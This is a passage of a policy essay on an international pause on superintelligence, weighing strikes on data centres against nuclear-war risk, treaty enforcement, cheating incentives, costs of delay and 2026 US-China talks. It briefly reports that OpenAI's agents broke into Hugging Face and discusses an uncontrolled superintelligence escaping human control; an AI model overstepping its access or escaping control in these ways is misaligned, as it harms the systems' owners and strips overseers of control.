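Let p be the chance that the forbidden data centre would lead to extinction, s the chance that a strike would prevent this and not merely postpone it, and q the chance that the strike would start a full nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, the strike saves lives on average when

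8 × p × s > 5 × q.

If the chance of catastrophe were 20% and a strike were certain to prevent it, it would be worth accepting up to a 32% risk of nuclear war. If the strike had only a 10% chance of working, the acceptable risk would fall to about 3%. Even someone who thought catastrophe 99% likely would then accept no more than a 16% risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends a good deal on whether the target could rebuild after a strike.

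North Korea could not easily replace stolen chips. Its nuclear arsenal could kill millions but is too small for the kind of war that Xia and colleagues modelled. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and it makes its own chips, so it could rebuild after a strike. A strike on China would therefore be much harder to justify than Yudkowsky's North Korean example, and a strike on the United States would be at least as hard to justify as one on China.

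Supporters of the proposal point out that Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not start wars. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. A somewhat closer precedent came in April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites after a chemical attack. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its nuclear-armed ally, Russia, had troops in the country but did not retaliate. The attackers took care to avoid Russian forces, which would be impossible if the target were a Russian data centre.

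### Countries that never signed

A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, which any of the five permanent members can veto. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, although Israel called it self-defence. A strike on a data centre in a country that had not joined a pause treaty would face the same legal objection.

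Defenders of the proposal compare it to the ban on biological weapons. Few people would expect the world to tolerate a country that openly bred a new plague just because it had never signed the convention. Defenders also expect that once the major powers agreed on a ban, small countries would give in long before anyone used force. Both arguments are reasonable, but the comparison works only if most governments already see superintelligence as that kind of danger.

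Another objection is unfairness to poorer countries, which did little to create the danger, hold very few of the chips and might gain the most from better medicine or teaching. Under the draft, either the United States or China could block a decision against itself, so in practice only weaker countries would have to fear an attack. India made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its future foreign minister Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

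Yudkowsky's version would at least impose the same ban on every country. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their bombs, but under his version the United States and China would have to stop their own frontier training, giving up far more than anyone else. People in poorer countries would also die if someone else's superintelligence escaped control. These points answer the complaint about the rule but not the one about its enforcement. Governments could make the arrangement fairer by giving poorer countries cheap access to existing models or by paying them to join, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does.

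### Would powerful countries keep their word?

One critic of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay agrees that private violence is wrong and useless, but thinks a treaty would fail too, because powerful countries ignore international law when it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full invasion in 2022, and no country sent troops to stop it. North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

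Other readers drew different lessons from the same cases. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and first tested a bomb in 2006, almost 21 years later. The treaty may not have caused all of that delay, but a two-decade pause on AI would be a great success. Western countries gave Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, more than the critic acknowledges. The Budapest Memorandum also had no inspectors and set no penalties. It mostly obliged the signatories to consult each other and to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

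Still, Ukraine's allies held back partly because Russia has nuclear weapons, and other countries would have the same reason to hold back if China or the United States broke a pause. The critic adds that modern governments often make the strongest possible threat, retreat halfway and declare success. The decades of sanctions on Iran show that governments can sometimes keep up pressure even when it hurts them too, but this is much easier against a country without nuclear weapons.

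A pause between the United States and China would therefore have to depend mainly on both countries wanting it to continue. If one broke it, the other's most believable response would be to restart its own programme.

### The attraction of getting there first

The critic's second point is that leaders see AI differently from nuclear war. American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, whoever fired first. A government may believe that the first country to build superintelligence will win permanently, without facing retaliation. The critic thinks this belief is probably false, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the winner as well, but governments that hold the belief will still act on it. Arms control also saved the superpowers money, because nuclear weapons are expensive to keep, while an AI pause would mean giving up money that AI makes.

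Suppose a government assigns a value of 10 to building a superintelligence first and keeping control of it, 4 to a continued pause, and 0 to losing control. If it thinks the chance of losing control is p, the expected value of secretly breaking the pause is 10 × (1 − p). The pause is better only when p is above 60%.

Now suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching the secret project in time, and discovery leads to an open race that the government values at 1. Breaking the pause is then worth

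0.5 × 10 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × 1,

and the pause is better whenever p is above 30%. The numbers are invented, but they show how inspection and fear of the technology can make up for each other. With fairly good inspection, governments would not have to be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky to keep a pause.

A reader who replied to the critic argued that the obstacle is the American government and the leading AI companies, which have already decided to race and win. On this view, they are ahead and expect enormous wealth and power, so they don't want to sign an agreement, whatever other countries want. That fits the American position in 2026 fairly well. Their unwillingness would matter less if voters or Congress forced a change, since the companies can't continue without permits, electricity and courts.

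### No agreement about the danger

According to the critic, a treaty of this kind needs something close to a scientific consensus, which does not exist. Even a consensus may not be enough, since governments have cut emissions much less than they promised despite decades of broad agreement among climate scientists. With AI, decisive evidence might arrive only when it is too late to act.

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance. That is unusually high concern about one's own field, but it is far from agreement that a ban is necessary.

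In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. They think attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those organisations getting things right. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse and accidents. If they are right, a pause would have serious drawbacks and prevent very little harm.

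One reply to the critic is that governments don't need the kind of proof that scientists want, and military planners prepare for threats far less likely than 5%. Another is that people outside the industry rarely dispute that machines much smarter than humans would be dangerous. They mostly doubt that anyone will build them soon, and mass unemployment or a serious accident could change their minds quickly. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a rule, and agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, but the result suggests that public opinion is not the main obstacle.

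### Would a leaky treaty favour the worst developers?

The critic's most serious objection is that a flawed treaty could be worse than none, because careful companies such as Anthropic would obey it while dictatorships would cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A dictator would then be more likely to control the eventual superintelligence, and the critic can imagine futures under such a ruler that are worse than extinction.

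This danger is real, but it depends on whether a country that cheated could get enough hardware. The Soviet Union could make its weapons in laboratories that looked like vaccine plants. Russia today has no factory that can make frontier AI chips, and under the draft treaty it could not buy any without inspection. It would have to train on old or smuggled chips, or find much better methods. China is more likely to be able to cheat because it has both chips and researchers. One of the replies suggests that a flawed treaty would still gain at least a decade, since China would take that long to catch up. That seems much too optimistic, given how closely Chinese models have followed American ones.

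Another reply is to compare the two risks. If a treaty made a permanent dictatorship 1% more likely but an uncontrolled superintelligence 5% less likely, many people would accept it, but someone who considered the dictatorship more than five times as bad would refuse. Neither percentage comes from evidence. The comparison also leaves out the chance that a race without a treaty would end in dictatorship, which could happen in the United States too if a few people controlled the winning system.

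The critic calls for a wider and more desperate search for an alternative policy but does not propose one. That search would need time, which is the main thing a pause would provide.

### What waiting would cost

A pause would delay whatever good superintelligence might do. About 62 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, a ten-year pause would result in 620 million preventable deaths, equal to about 7.6% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 7.6 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, which is still very hopeful, a reduction of about 0.8 points would be enough.

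On these figures, someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10% should support it, but someone who puts the whole risk at half a per cent should not, because even a perfect pause could reduce it by no more than that. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, if their lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Many people reject that way of counting. A long pause could also be dangerous, for example if it left the world less able to deal with a pandemic.

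Critics also fear the organisation that enforces the pause. It could decide who may own chips and which research is legal, and a government that dominated it could use inspections to spy on rivals or hold them back. Some say that only a worldwide tyranny could ban superintelligence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought the same about stopping every country from getting the bomb. The spread of nuclear weapons then slowed greatly, and hardly anyone has ever had to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. Yudkowsky thinks a ban on superintelligence would be an equally small burden for nearly everyone.

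He is right about the first years of a pause, when inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. The burden would grow if better methods let people train dangerous models on a few chips. Another reader suggests giving the agency a very narrow mandate, so that it could not extend its powers to other uses of computers. This would reassure governments, but it might prevent the agency from keeping up with new methods. A treaty could keep the power in MIRI's draft to change technical limits quickly, but leave decisions about any new powers to the member states.

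### Where the companies stand

The heads of the leading AI companies now speak about slowing down more openly than they did a year ago. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested a few days later that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

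None of the companies offered to stop. Outside evaluators could report that a model was dangerous, and a government could act on the report, but the companies did not commit to any response of their own. Competitors also risk breaking competition law if they agree to hold back products, so they may need a government's permission to do what Amodei suggests.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. AP described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

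Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, was one of the three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage in 2025. On 22 November he published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine humans staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wants researchers to leave their "default path" and build technology that gives people more control over their lives. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

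### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to warn each other about major AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

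Bessent described its purpose in a speech on 10 November. The two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release, keep the technology under human judgement, and alert each other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to limit AI development, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures.

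Trump and Xi Jinping then met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump also told the gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, the word his administration now uses for all AI. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements.

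The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He was under pressure at the time over a growing number of technology outages in the United States, and had already replaced the White House's cyber director following the outages.

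Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on one more specific point, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA notes that the new understanding does not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

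The agreement between Trump and Xi would not slow AI development either. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the usual American argument against a pause, and Chinese officials can make it equally well by pointing to the more capable American models.

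According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date for the second round of the dialogue, but it is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Even a successful round would mostly have dealt with testing and warnings of accidents.

### What would have to change

The most important change would be for leaders to stop believing that the first country to build superintelligence will control it. As long as the American and Chinese governments believe this, each will see a pause as a way of losing. Xi's call for human control and Trump's remark about a technology that may be "too super" show some unease, but neither man has said that his own country's superintelligence would be as dangerous as his rival's.

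A disaster might persuade governments to agree to a pause. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects deadly mistakes by military AI to keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The history of arms control offers some support for this. After the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962, they agreed on a hotline the following June and a ban on most nuclear tests in August. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time both had thousands of warheads. The new AI channel resembles the hotline, but AI may advance too quickly for governments to wait another nine years before agreeing on limits.

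A crisis could also make a pause less likely. If a Chinese model caused it, American leaders might decide to develop AI faster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the American government responded with a voluntary accord.

The United States would also have to make a promise that outlasted one president. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. China would have good reason to doubt an American pause that rested only on Trump's friendship with Xi.

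The United States and China would need a way to check compliance without giving away their companies' secrets. Before agreeing on a pause, they could register large data centres and test inspection methods at a few sites. These steps would cost little and would be useful under almost any later agreement. But the chip dispute makes even these steps harder, since China is likely to see a register as another way for the United States to find and cut off its chip supply.

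Some American policies might unintentionally make a later pause easier. Trump has said he will penalise companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. If he does, more of the world's AI hardware will be subject to American law. Limits on chip exports and on renting chips abroad would also slow China if the United States paused first.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a pause that began only under his successor would have to cover far more chips. But Trump's own position could change before then, in response to a serious incident or pressure from voters. He has already rejected global regulation and announced joint guardrails with China within the same two days.
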